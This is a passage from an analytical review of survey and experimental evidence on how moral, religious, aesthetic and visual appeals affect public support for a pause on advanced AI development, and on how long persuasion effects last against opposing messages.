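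In the last study, earlier participants returned after 75 or 573 days for a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. AI use was 42% lower for each additional standard deviation of moralisation in the earlier survey. After so long, people were unlikely to be avoiding AI just to be consistent with their previous answers. But the delay doesn't show that conviction caused them to avoid it, because people who already avoided AI at the time of the first survey, for whatever reason, would probably still avoid it.

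These people don't necessarily support a pause. An illustrator may want AI art banned and have no opinion about training more powerful systems. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues measured opposition to uses of AI, so we can't infer from their results how many supporters of a pause would want it to continue after a regulator had found the systems safe.

### What makes a use of AI acceptable

People accept some uses of AI and reject others, which a general moral dislike of AI can't explain. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 589 Americans about 100 uses and treatments of AI. Each participant judged 12, so each use or treatment was judged by about 70 people. Participants marked whether it was risky, benefited someone, was dishonest, was unnatural or reduced accountability, then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7. Average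 ratings ranged from 1.31 for letting AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant.

For uses by organisations, the relationship was

acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risky + 1.05 × beneficial − 2.27 × dishonest − 2.62 × unnatural − 0.99 × less accountable

Each term on the right is the share of people who ticked that quality. If half of them call a use unnatural instead of none, its predicted rating falls by 1.3 points. The same increase in the share who ticked risk lowers the predicted rating by 0.8 points. The coefficient for benefit was not statistically significant here, although benefit was the strongest predictor for personal uses.

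Across all 100 items, the five qualities predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability, compared with 69.6% for risk and benefit alone. Eriksson and colleagues emphasise this gap, which suggests that people object to dishonesty and unnaturalness even where they see little danger. But risk and benefit alone predicted most of what all five qualities did, so moral judgements about AI also depend heavily on consequences.

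The 91.4% figure probably overstates how well the model predicts acceptability. Participants ticked the qualities just before rating acceptability, and someone who disliked a use could have ticked every bad quality. To check this, the researchers averaged the ticks of people who found a use acceptable with those of people who found it unacceptable, giving both sides equal weight. The qualities then predicted 46.6% of the variation. The two sides largely agreed about which uses were risky, dishonest or unnatural, but agreed much less about which were beneficial.

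These results are compatible with the single factor that Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found, because that factor describes how people differ, while the five qualities describe how uses of AI differ. Someone who objects to all AI can still object more to an AI that launches missiles than to one that paints. But all of the categories on the list were about using or treating AI, and none was about whether companies should build more powerful systems.

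### Moral and practical arguments against a technology

*Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, 2022) reports three randomised experiments that tested whether moral arguments turn American adults against a technology more effectively than practical ones. The first experiment was about crime-surveillance technology, and the other two were about algorithms that help employers choose whom to hire. All participants read a neutral description of the technology. Everyone outside the control group also read either a moral argument against it, about harm, unfairness or lost liberty, or a practical argument that it was expensive and inefficient.

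The table gives the effects in standard deviations compared with the control group. Moral conviction is how much people said their position was connected to their core moral beliefs and their sense of right and wrong.

| Experiment | Argument | Opposition to the technology | Moral conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance, 2,151 people | Harm | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| | Liberty | +0.42 | +0.16 |
| | Cost | +0.43 | −0.10 (not significant) |
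| Hiring, 1,590 people | Harm and fairness | +0.44 | +0.22 |
| | Cost | +0.46 | −0.15 |
| Hiring, 1,015 people | Harm and fairness | +0.78 | +0.55 |
| | Cost | +0.67 | −0.20 |

The moral and practical arguments persuaded people about equally. In the first two experiments, each group had more than 500 people, so a real difference of 0.2 standard deviations would probably have shown up. But the arguments produced different kinds of opposition. The moral arguments made people see their position as more of a moral matter, while the practical ones made them see it as less of one.

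Demand effects could account for some of the change in conviction, because the moral text on hiring included words such as "immoral" and participants then answered questions about their moral beliefs. Kodapanakkal and colleagues had a better check in their third experiment, a bargaining game with real payoffs. Each player chose one of six policies, from full use of the algorithm to none, and was told that the other player held the opposite view. The two reached a deal only if they chose the same policy, so a player who refused to compromise risked getting nothing. People who had read the moral argument conceded 0.16 standard deviations less than the control group. They were also more likely to back an uncompromising candidate for mayor. Other measures gave mixed results. For example, the moral argument didn't significantly reduce support for a candidate willing to negotiate.

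The moral arguments also made people angrier and more disgusted, and the researchers suggest that these emotions led people to see the issue as a moral one. Fear was unrelated to moral conviction. If that also holds for AI risk, a frightening article like Roniger's could win support for a pause without making people see the pause as a moral issue. This part of the analysis was exploratory and correlational, so it is only weak evidence.

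Whether a moral argument beats a practical one may depend on the audience. Luttrell, Phillip-Muller and Petty (2019), in *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages*, gave people arguments against their existing opinions. Moral arguments worked better on those who already based their opinion on morality, and practical arguments worked better on those who didn't. If the same is true of a pause, campaigners would do better to use moral arguments on someone who believes it would be wrong to delay AI because it could cure diseases, and practical ones on someone who has never given AI much thought. This inference is plausible, but it comes from research on other topics, including recycling.

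### Moral reframing and purity

A moral argument can also fail because it appeals to values the audience doesn't share. *Moral reframing* means arguing for a policy from values the audience already holds. For example, researchers persuaded some American conservatives to view same-sex marriage more favourably by describing same-sex couples as proud and patriotic Americans.

Most studies of reframing draw on moral foundations theory, which originally divided moral concerns into five kinds: care and fairness, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity, which bind groups together. According to the theory, liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives give the other three more weight than liberals do.

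In 2013, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found that environmental messages in newspapers and videos mostly appealed to care. They then wrote a message that appealed to purity and described pollution as disgusting. It increased conservatives' environmental concern, support for environmental laws and belief in global warming more than a care message did, according to *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives’ Pro-Environmentalism?* (Kim, Hammond and Milfont, 2023). A later study in Turkey also found that a purity message narrowed the political divide in environmental attitudes. Other researchers had some success with messages that combined loyalty, authority and purity.

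Kim and colleagues tested the three values separately on 705 Americans. They first checked that readers could recognise the value each message expressed, and 64% to 70% chose the right description out of six. None of the messages narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives more than an ordinary environmental message did, either in intentions to conserve or in willingness to receive more information.

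The results may differ partly because the studies compared purity with different messages. Feinberg and Willer compared it with care, so their result could mean that purity attracts conservatives or that the care message put them off. Kim and colleagues used a control message without any special moral content, which is a better test of whether purity adds anything. But their groups had only about 175 people each. By the usual standard of 80% power, a study with groups that size could reliably detect only a change of about 0.3 or more in the correlation between conservatism and environmental intentions, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

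The studies also measured different outcomes. Kim and colleagues didn't measure support for policies. Hurst and Stern's earlier study found that reframing increased conservatives' support for moving away from fossil fuels but had little effect on their intentions or their interest in learning more. The two studies therefore agree more than they seem to, and neither rules out an effect on support for a policy such as a pause.

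Evidence from other topics is mixed too. Voelkel and Feinberg (2018), in *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, found that reframed arguments could weaken people's attachment to their own side's candidate in the 2016 US presidential election. But in their second study, the key statistical test was not significant for two of the three outcomes and only marginal for the third. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* notes that several experiments were not designed to test whether conservatives also respond to arguments about care and fairness. If they do, reframing may be unnecessary.

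Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (*Red, blue, and morally alike*, 2026) found that care and compassion was the top value of most liberals and most conservatives. In three experiments with 3,455 people in total, climate messages that matched a person's own top value modestly increased outcomes such as concern and policy support. Messages based on a wrong guess about that value backfired among moderates and conservatives. A campaign that sends every Republican a purity argument would therefore be wrong about the top value of most of them.

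No published experiment appears to have tested whether moral reframing affects support for a pause. A campaign might appeal to loyalty by accusing a few companies of gambling with the country's future, or to purity by accusing them of polluting its culture. Eriksson and colleagues' survey found that people judge unnatural uses of AI harshly. That doesn't show that a purity argument would work, because participants were judging uses of AI, not reading arguments, and calling AI unnatural may not persuade people who don't already see it that way. If a campaign doesn't know its audience's values, the safest moral appeal to test first is care for other people, which is already part of the usual safety argument.

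### Conviction and a pause that is meant to end

Moral conviction among supporters could help a campaign. Kodapanakkal and colleagues cite research linking it to political engagement and collective action, and Luttrell and Togans (2021) cite evidence that people with moralised attitudes are less likely to give in to group pressure or opposing arguments. People who support a pause out of moral conviction might keep supporting it through months of advertising by technology companies, and might be harder to win over with an alternative such as mandatory safety standards.

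The same firmness could make a pause hard to lift. To use invented numbers, suppose 60% of the public supports a pause, and a third of those supporters would want to keep it whatever a regulator found. If the regulator then reports that people can control the new systems, 20% of the public will still want the pause, plus anyone who doesn't believe the report. If moral messages had raised the share of firm supporters from a third to two-thirds, the 20% would be 40%. The October 2025 statement calls for a prohibition that would be lifted only with "strong public buy-in", which would be hard to get if 40% of the public opposed lifting it whatever the regulator found.

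Whether this is harmful depends partly on how much one trusts the regulator. Companies would stand to gain or lose billions of dollars from the finding, and a public that is slow to accept it could protect everyone if it were premature. But if the systems are safe and could speed up medical research, people would die because of the delay, and a supporter who won't look at the evidence can't tell which situation they are in.

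Moral conviction could also make a pause harder to pass. Legislators might have to accept a shorter pause or a narrower definition of superintelligence to win enough votes, and supporters who see the issue as one of right and wrong may punish them for compromising. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Moral Gridlock?*, refusing to compromise may suit groups fighting for a policy on moral grounds, but it can leave legislatures unable to act.

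A single message probably wouldn't do much to make people oppose a technology regardless of the facts. The moral arguments in Kodapanakkal and colleagues' experiments raised conviction by between 0.16 and 0.55 standard deviations, measured immediately after people read them. The researchers didn't ask whether participants would still oppose the technology if it proved harmless. Someone can connect a position to their core moral beliefs and still give it up when the facts change.

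### Moral objections that depend on facts

The objection that companies are gambling with people's lives without their consent would be much weaker if the systems proved safe. A referendum in favour of building them would weaken it further, although the losing side and people in other countries could still say they had not consented.

Questions about consequence insensitivity can misclassify people who oppose AI for reasons other than its safety or benefits. Consider an illustrator who opposes AI art because companies trained their systems on artists' work without permission. Asked whether she would still oppose it if it proved safe and beneficial, she would truthfully say yes, because her objection is about permission. She would count as insensitive to consequences, yet she might change her mind if the companies licensed the work fairly and paid for it. A survey about a pause could avoid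 this mistake by asking supporters which of several developments would end their support, such as a finding of safety, a public vote or a law making companies liable for harm.

Some of the qualities that Eriksson and colleagues studied also suggest remedies, though an objection that can be remedied is still a moral one. If people object to a use of AI because it reduces accountability, a law could name somebody who is responsible. If they object to dishonesty, a company could disclose that it is using AI.

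An objection can be reasonable even if no fact could answer it. Most people wouldn't start to favour torture if they learned that it worked. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that absolute moral opposition to AI could be reasonable, and asks whether it is, given what people know about AI and about how moralisation works.

Of the qualities people object to in uses of AI, unnaturalness seems the hardest to change with evidence about safety or consent. In Eriksson and colleagues' survey, 97% of those who judged a romantic relationship with an AI robot called it unnatural. Familiarity might make a use seem less unnatural. People with more experience of a use generally found it less so, though that could also be because people who find a use unnatural are less likely to try it.

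## Evidence on spiritual and aesthetic appeals

Someone who calls AI unnatural may mean that humans have no right to make it, which is a spiritual objection, or that whatever a machine makes is lifeless, which is an aesthetic one. None of the experiments on AI described so far gave people either kind of argument and then asked about a pause. The available evidence is indirect and consists of religious leaders' statements, surveys of what believers think about AI, an experiment on religion and climate change, and a 2020 experiment that paired short texts about AI with pictures.

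### Three religious arguments

Religious critics of AI use at least three arguments. Jones (2025) makes all of them in *God, Humanity and AI*, an essay on the website of a branch of the Seventh-day Adventist Church. One is about human dignity. If God made humans in his own image, nobody may treat them as obsolete. In 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention, a large American Protestant denomination, called on leaders to use AI in ways that uphold humanity as "the crowning achievement of God's creation".

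Another argument is about idolatry, giving a created thing the devotion owed to God. Jones mentions an engineer who founded a "church of AI", and warns that future systems could lead people astray in ways closer to the figures of apocalyptic prophecy than to the golden calf. The third argument is that people who try to overcome human weakness and death without God are usurping his role, or "playing God".

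These arguments support different policies. The table gives the policy that seems to follow most directly from each, though believers could reasonably disagree.

| Argument | What is wrong | Most direct policy | Would proof that people can control AI answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | AI makes people seem replaceable | Protection for workers and children, with humans making important decisions | Partly |
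| Idolatry | People trust or worship a machine as they should God | Limits on chatbots that act as spiritual authorities | No |
| Playing God | People try to create a superior mind or escape death | A permanent ban on building such minds | No |

None of them leads naturally to a pause that ends once people can control the systems. This may be why religious leaders who write to politicians often add a safety argument. In May 2025 a group of American evangelical leaders told President Trump that they wanted AI tools that cure diseases, but "not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". That objection does not depend on religious belief. Jones recommends licensing, safety standards and legal liability for AI companies, which are also common secular proposals.

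### What Leo XIV has asked for

Pope Leo XIV's statements are just as mixed. In 2025 he said the Church was "not against the advances of technology, not at all", but he feared the human heart would be lost as technology developed, according to Catholic News Service's *Pope nixes 'virtual pope' idea, explains concerns about AI*. His first encyclical, a long letter of Church teaching published on 25 May 2026, went further. The Straits Times' *Pope Leo urges world to ‘slow down’ on AI* reports that he wanted politics to be "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". His concerns included misinformation, war, workers' rights and children's safety, which a secular reader could share.

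Leo also wrote that regulating AI was not enough and that it "must be disarmed". PauseAI's *Let’s disarm AI, says Pope Leo* used the phrase in its headline, but also quoted his explanation that disarming AI means preventing it from dominating humanity, not rejecting technology. This goal is compatible with a pause, but Leo asked for a slowdown and tighter control. In the CBS News survey, far more people wanted to slow AI down than to stop it.

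In September 2026 a reporter asked Pope Leo what the United States and China should do about catastrophic risks from AI. He replied that people should take the concerns of AI experts seriously and that these were not "fake news", according to The Korea Times' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026). He added that he was not in panic mode and slept at night. A message test that quoted this answer would test a pope's appeal to expert opinion.

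It would also test what people think of Leo. He had angered Trump by criticising the Iran war, and Trump has called fears about rogue AI a hoax, so some Americans may judge the message by which of the two men they prefer. AP's *‘Love my woke pope’* (2026) describes how the encyclical went viral, with an Instagram account with more than 3 million followers posting a video about it captioned "Love my woke pope (I'm not even Catholic)".

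The post is evidence that Leo can reach people outside his Church, but not that he persuades them. The word "woke" suggests that some of his new admirers saw him as an ally in arguments they were already having. To separate the pope's effect from his argument's, researchers would have to give several groups the same text and vary whether it is attributed to Leo, a scientist or nobody.

### What religious audiences think

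*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* cites national surveys from 2018 and 2019 in which less religious Americans held more positive views of AI. More recent research suggests that many believers are wary of AI but also place a good deal of trust in it.

The research firm Barna surveyed 1,514 US adults in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors in December. Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* gives these figures, among others:

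| | Practising Christians | Pastors |
|---|---|---|
| Would trust AI with their spiritual growth | 48% | 12% |
| Worry about AI misinterpreting scripture | 83% | 94% |
| Worry about AI acting as a replacement for God | 65% | 79% |
| Worry about AI replacing pastors or other spiritual leaders | 72% | 63% |

Among practising Christians, 34% also agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's. Barna concludes that the Christians most open to AI are often also the most unsettled by it, but the published percentages don't establish this. Since 48% and 65% add up to 113%, at least 13% of practising Christians must both trust AI with their spiritual growth and worry about it replacing God. The overlap could be much larger, but to show that trust and worry go together, Barna would need to compare the worries of those who trust AI with the worries of those who don't.

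The most common worry in the table, that a chatbot will get the Bible wrong, is a poor basis for a pause because someone who holds it may just want a better chatbot. The fear that AI will replace God is closer to the argument about idolatry, but it too is about how people use AI. Barna doesn't report asking about limits on AI development.

Zheng, Law and colleagues, in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, also found religious people more open to AI than one might expect. In two preregistered surveys of Americans in 2025, with 695 participants in total, more religious people asked chatbots for moral advice more often, as the researchers had predicted. How often people prayed and attended services correlated with how often they asked AI for moral advice (0.31 in the first survey and 0.33 in the second). The link remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, social status and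 politics.

Religious people seem to seek more moral advice from chatbots mainly because they seek more of it from everyone. How often people consulted 13 other sources, none of them AI or explicitly religious, statistically accounted for 81% of the link in the first survey and 66% in the second. The questionnaire may also explain part of the link. It measured prayer, religious attendance and advice-seeking on the same scale, from "never" to "once a day or more", so people inclined to pick high numbers would appear both more religious and more likely to consult chatbots. The correlation was weaker, at 0.21 and 0.27, when Zheng and colleagues used a question with different answer options, which asked people how religious they considered themselves.

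Even a strong link would give a campaign little evidence about support for a pause. A churchgoer can ask a chatbot how to settle a quarrel with her sister and still think that nobody should build more powerful AI. Zheng and colleagues also mention an AI "priest" on Catholic.com that lost its clerical title within two days of launch, after a public backlash. Many critics may have objected to a machine posing as a priest rather than to one answering questions about Catholicism.

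These surveys still give reason not to assume that churchgoers will be sympathetic to a spiritual appeal. Pastors' views are a particularly poor guide to those of their congregations, since practising Christians were four times as likely as pastors to trust AI with their spiritual growth. Both surveys were also finished before Leo published his encyclical, so neither can show whether it changed Catholics' minds.

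### When faith makes people less worried

Religious belief can also be a reason not to worry about a catastrophe. In 2017 the US congressman Tim Walberg told constituents that if climate change was a real problem, God "can take care of it". *Telling Americans God is In Control of Earth's Future Saps Their Concern* reports two studies of this idea. In a survey of more than 5,300 Americans, those who agreed that God would not allow humans to destroy the Earth were less concerned about climate change and less supportive of policies to address it, even after adjusting for politics and other aspects of religion.

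The second study was an experiment with more than 3,300 Americans. Some read a fictitious article about a consensus among religious scholars that God, not human beings, controls the Earth's future. Others read an almost identical article saying the reverse, and a control group read nothing. Compared with people who read that humans were in control, those who read that God was in control were less likely to call climate change a major problem or to think it required new policies. On a small measure of behaviour, they were also less likely to request information about the climate from a government agency.

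The study's title implies that the article about God reduced concern, but that claim relies on comparing the two articles with each other. The researchers also write that the article about humans had the stronger influence and made people more inclined to see climate change as a threat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the control group called climate change a major problem, compared with 57% of those who read about God and 67% of those who read about humans. The articles would differ by 10 points, but only 3 would come from the article about God.

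An equivalent message about AI would be that God will not let machines destroy humanity. It might well reduce support for a pause, and a campaigner who speaks in churches should expect to hear it. But it would address only the fear of extinction. Someone who thinks that building a superhuman mind is idolatry would still object, because they think the act is wrong whatever its consequences.

The article that increased concern is harder to adapt. When the subject is climate, "humans are in control" means that the outcome depends on what people do, but when the subject is AI, it could mean that people can manage the technology, which is an argument against a pause. A text about AI would have to say that humans are responsible for what they build without implying that they can control it.

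Many believers would also reject an article that says God isn't in control. A pastor would be more likely to preach stewardship, the belief that God has entrusted the Earth to human care, which keeps God in charge while giving people a duty to act. The invented spiritual paragraph at the start used the same idea when it described humanity's place in creation as "a gift and a trust". The researchers recommend that climate campaigns enlist religious leaders to talk about human responsibility, and note that a campaign against hookworm in the American South did something similar about a century ago. But neither of their articles contained a stewardship message, so the experiment is only indirect evidence that one would work.

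There are other reasons to doubt that the results apply to AI. American conservatives have had decades to form a view of climate change, and many religious conservatives associate climate policy with their political opponents. AI has divided the parties less, and evangelical leaders have already spoken out against uncontrollable machines, so believers might be easier to persuade about AI than about the climate. But stewardship applies more obviously to forests and rivers, which believers think God made, than to computer programs made by humans.

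### Ugly or empty

Aesthetic arguments against AI come in two versions, which have different implications for a pause. One is that machine-made culture is ugly, with dull songs and pictures that all have the same greasy look. The other is that it is empty even when it looks or sounds good, because nobody meant anything by it.

If AI songs are dull because the machines aren't yet good enough, a pause on more powerful systems would keep them dull. Someone who hates AI music for its poor quality might even hope for rapid progress. The argument that AI music is empty doesn't have this problem, because better machines would produce more convincing imitations that still had nobody behind them. But it supports labels on AI-made work or limits on existing generators more directly than it supports a pause.

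Many people object to AI art, but Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues measured opposition to the art itself, not support for limits on AI development. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on six themes, none of which was art or culture. In Engagious's dial tests, the passage about dehumanisation was the closest to an aesthetic message, but Engagious couldn't separate its effect from the effects of other changes to the script.

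An experiment could test whether people dislike AI music because it sounds bad or because no person is behind it. Researchers would play everyone the same song, tell a random half that a musician wrote it and the other half that a machine did, and then ask how much they liked it. If people liked it less when they believed that a machine had made it, the sound couldn't be the reason. Researchers could then ask whether participants support labels on AI music, limits on music generators and a pause on more powerful systems. Being told that a machine wrote the song might increase support for the first two but not the third, in which case a campaign for a pause would gain little from people's dislike of AI music. Studies that measure only whether people like AI-made art can't show whether disliking it affects support for a pause.

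### Frightening pictures

A campaign can also use an aesthetic presentation without making an aesthetic argument, by putting a frightening picture next to an ordinary warning. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* tested this on 1,936 Americans in March 2020. Every participant read a definition of AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of 16 combinations of four texts and four sets of pictures, with about 120 people in each group.

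| Texts | Pictures |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| AI can improve lives and solve many problems | An Amazon Echo speaker and the Siri logo |
| AI brings dangers and could end humanity | Two friendly-looking robots |
| Both statements | Film villains: a Terminator robot, the Skynet logo and Ultron |

The researchers measured support for AI by averaging three answers, on a scale from 0 to 4: support for developing AI, support for public funding of AI research, and opposition to banning AI altogether. On average, the pictures made no detectable difference, but a picture's effect seemed to depend on the text beside it. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the hopeful text with the speaker and the Siri logo, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the warning with the film villains. The researchers suggest that a picture reinforces a text when both have the same message.

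The gap of 0.48 points is 12% of the scale, about four times the usual effect of an article on support for regulating AI. But it is the gap between the highest and lowest of 16 groups, and groups this size would differ by about 0.3 points on average between highest and lowest even if no text or picture had any effect. Reassuringly, the highest and lowest groups were the two combinations one would expect. The interaction between texts and pictures was also statistically significant (*p* = 0.01), although the test would have detected any pattern of interaction, including ones that made no sense. Pictures reinforced texts in one earlier experiment on climate change but not in another.

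The experiment also cannot separate how the pictures looked from what they referred to. Anyone who recognises the Terminator will remember a story in which machines try to exterminate humanity, so the picture is also a short argument about loss of control. Testing the look alone would require two drawings of the same data centre or robot, one menacing and one attractive. The researchers published results for the average of the three outcome questions rather than for each one, so the pictures' effect on support for a ban on all AI, which is much more drastic than a pause, is unknown.

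### Predictions to test

The evidence is too indirect to show which of these appeals a campaign should use, but it suggests some predictions. Researchers could check most of them by adding texts or questions to the test of four appeals described earlier.

| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| A text saying that God made people responsible for what they build raises support for a pause more than a text saying that God will protect humanity | No difference between the two |
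| A text about playing God raises support for a permanent ban more than a stewardship text does | The two raise it equally |
| A text about idolatry does more for limits on spiritual chatbots than for a pause | It raises support for both equally |
| A text about empty machine-made culture does more for labels and limits on generators than for a pause | It raises support for both equally |
| Leo's name makes a text more persuasive to Harris voters than to Trump voters | His name has the same effect on both |
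| A frightening picture adds more to a warning than to a neutral text | It adds the same to both, or nothing |

Researchers should prioritize testing the first prediction, because a campaign that gets it wrong could lose support by talking about God. They should include a group that reads the same facts without any mention of God, since the climate study shows that comparing two articles can easily leave unclear which one had the effect. They should also compare religious and secular participants, because a text that persuades churchgoers might irritate everyone else.

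The prediction about pictures would be the most expensive to test. The test needs four groups, each reading either a warning or a neutral text, with or without the picture. It would compare the picture's effect on support for a pause when shown with the warning to its effect when shown with the neutral text. Detecting a 5-point difference between those effects with 80% power would take about 3,140 people per group. At $2.50 per participant, that comes to about $31,000, which a campaign could justify if it was about to pay for thousands of posters.

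## Whether effects survive opposing messages, time and the step to action

A poster that raises support for a pause by 5 points in a survey will almost certainly have a smaller effect on a street. Researchers pay survey participants to read the message, nobody argues against it, and participants answer the questions within minutes. Ticking "support" also takes almost no effort.

Suppose a message persuades 5 of every 100 people who read it, opposing messages reverse half of that effect, and 40% of what remains lasts a month. That leaves 1 person in 100. If one in ten of those people signs a petition, the campaign gains one signature per 1,000 readers. Real losses may not multiply this way, because an opposing message may be more effective once people have half forgotten the first one.

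### When somebody argues back

*Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, reports two experiments on competing messages, one about limiting urban growth and the other about whether to let a hate group hold a rally. Some participants read arguments from one side and others from both, and some read the same argument more than once. Reading both sides reduced the influence of framing but did not eliminate it, and an argument's strength mattered more than how often people read it. A weak argument set against a strong one sometimes backfired.

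This is encouraging for a campaign with less money than its opponents. The alternative view is that the more common frame tends to win, which Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues call the "loudness hypothesis" in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In their count of news about AI from March to October 2020, 55% of the coverage presented AI as social progress and 33% as a Pandora's box. If this hypothesis were right, warnings about AI would have started well behind.

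In a 2010 study, Chong and Druckman found that competing messages neutralised each other when people received them together, but when the messages came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one. A pause campaign that advertises in spring could therefore lose to an opponent who advertises just before Congress votes, even if their arguments are equally good.

The most common argument against a pause is that China would take the lead. Polls give conflicting impressions of its strength. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that public opinion broadly matches the White House's talk of a race for dominance. Only 22% of the 3,488 adults in a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026) called American leadership in AI not too important or not at all important. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If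 It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that, when forced to choose in April 2026, most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. People can want American leadership and still rank it below safety. None of these polls measured how supporters of a pause respond when an opponent makes the argument about China.

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports a 2018 experiment that came somewhat closer. Americans were randomly assigned to read different messages about competition with China, then asked about military investment in AI and about cooperation. Most messages, including a nationalist one, barely changed people's preferences. The exception was a message about the risks of an arms race, which led to a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. This is a reason to doubt that a few lines about China would destroy support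 for a pause. But each participant read only one message, not two competing ones, and the questions were about different policies, years before the current debate.

Opponents can also argue that a pause would delay cures. The optimistic script that failed in Engagious's dial tests made sweeping claims about health, but a patient describing one drug that AI helped discover might be much harder to dismiss. Engagious also doesn't report whether the optimistic script reduced support for safety rules among people who had heard the other script.

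A campaign can answer an objection before its opponents raise it. In a 1999 meta-analysis, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe found that messages that raise and rebut objections persuade somewhat better than one-sided messages, while those that raise objections without rebutting them do somewhat worse. AI Impacts' small poll fits the second finding, since arguments shown with counterarguments lowered more estimates of the danger than they raised. At a Harvard event where Soares could reply to Kestin's objections, far more people raised their estimates than lowered them. The poll and the event differed in too many other ways to credit the replies for the different results, but a campaign could test the effect of rebuttals cheaply by adding one about China to half its leaflets.

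### What remains after a month

To measure decay, researchers question the same participants again and divide the later treatment effect by the first:

share remaining = treatment effect at follow-up / treatment effect immediately after the message

How long persuasion lasts varies a great deal. In 2006, Alan Gerber and colleagues randomised the timing and volume of about $2 million of television and radio advertising for the governor of Texas. The advertising had strong effects on voting preferences in daily telephone polls, but they soon disappeared. The effects of newspaper opinion articles lasted longer in two experiments by Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby (2018). The articles moved opinion by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the researchers could still detect an effect a month later.

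One likely reason is that an opinion article gives people an argument they can reconstruct, while an advertisement mostly leaves an impression. Chong and Druckman's 2010 study is consistent with this, since people who thought carefully about the information held steadier opinions. But Gerber and colleagues studied a choice between candidates, which other advertising and news kept influencing, so format may not be the whole explanation.

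The most durable effects come from conversations. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), David Broockman and Joshua Kalla report a field experiment with 501 voters in South Florida. Canvassers spent about ten minutes encouraging some voters to consider the perspective of transgender people, and talked to the others about recycling. The conversations about transgender people reduced prejudice for at least three months. They also increased support for an anti-discrimination law, even after voters saw opposing arguments. A pause campaign can't assume the same result, because the canvassers asked voters to recall being judged for being different, and few people have a comparable experience of losing control of a machine.

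The AI experiments described earlier measured their main effects in the same survey that presented the message. Some researchers have surveyed the same people about AI more than once, but without assigning them a message. Brewer and colleagues found in a 2020 panel that following technology news predicted change in support for AI. People choose what news to follow, so their interests could explain both their news habits and the change in support. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues likewise tracked convictions people already held.

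The effects of AI messages may not fade smoothly, because AI keeps returning to the news. Somebody who read about loss of control in June may have taken the Hugging Face attack in July as confirmation, while somebody in the control group saw it as an ordinary hacking story. In that case the treatment effect could grow.

The winner's curse can also make decay look worse than it is if a campaign follows up only its best-scoring message. If that message appears to gain 9 points but truly gains 3, and a second survey finds 3, it will seem to have lost two-thirds of its effect when it has lost none. A campaign can avoid this mistake by following up every message, or by measuring decay from the result of a separate confirmation test.

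### Agreement, priority and action

Few voters list AI among their top issues, so most Americans who support a pause don't treat AI as a priority. Surveys on gun control in the 1970s offer a precedent. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found that most Americans favoured requiring gun permits, but opponents were more likely to have written a letter or given money. A legislator who judged public opinion only by letters would have misjudged what the majority wanted.

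Issue importance is therefore a separate outcome from support, and researchers should measure it by making people choose between issues. If asked whether AI is important, most people will say yes, as they would about roads. They can less easily agree just to be polite if they have to pick the three most important issues from a list of twelve.

In a March 2024 experiment described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, Americans who read about rapid progress in AI models expected automation somewhat sooner but hardly changed their policy preferences. Menon and Zhang, who ran the experiment, conclude that urgency may not mobilise support for regulation or safety nets. Roniger found that strong emotions, both fear and hope, were associated with engagement such as reading up on the risks and talking about them. So the hopeful article might still suit a campaign that wants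 volunteers, even though it did less to build support for a pause. But people's temperaments could explain the link, as with her other findings about emotions.

Contacting a legislator does more to influence policy than answering a survey. In a field experiment in Michigan, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole (2015) randomised which state legislators received constituents' calls about an anti-bullying bill, and the calls raised the probability of a supportive vote by about 12 percentage points. Calls about a pause might have less effect because its opponents would be much richer. Still, a message that persuades few people but gets fifty of them to phone may do more than one that changes thousands of survey answers.

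Changing votes is harder still. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections, including nine of their own. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Contact long before election day sometimes had an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but that effect faded. Campaigns also had some success when they invested heavily in finding persuadable voters and the opposing candidate held an unusually unpopular position.

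In a general election, most voters already choose by party label, so one more leaflet has little effect. A referendum on a pause would lack those labels and might be easier to influence. The average effect of zero also covers only contact by campaigns, so it doesn't rule out that a large event or a candidate's own position on AI could change votes.

### The November 2026 elections

A few days before the midterm elections, Mousicos suggested that fears about AI could affect the result, citing a Bryson Gillette poll in which 61% of voters thought humans would keep little or no control over superintelligent AI. The closest evidence from after the elections concerns data centres. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, and large majorities opposed having one in their community. Most opponents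 voted for Democrats. Two Democrats who made the issue central to their campaigns, Sherrod Brown and Gina Hinojosa, won the races for Ohio senator and Texas governor.

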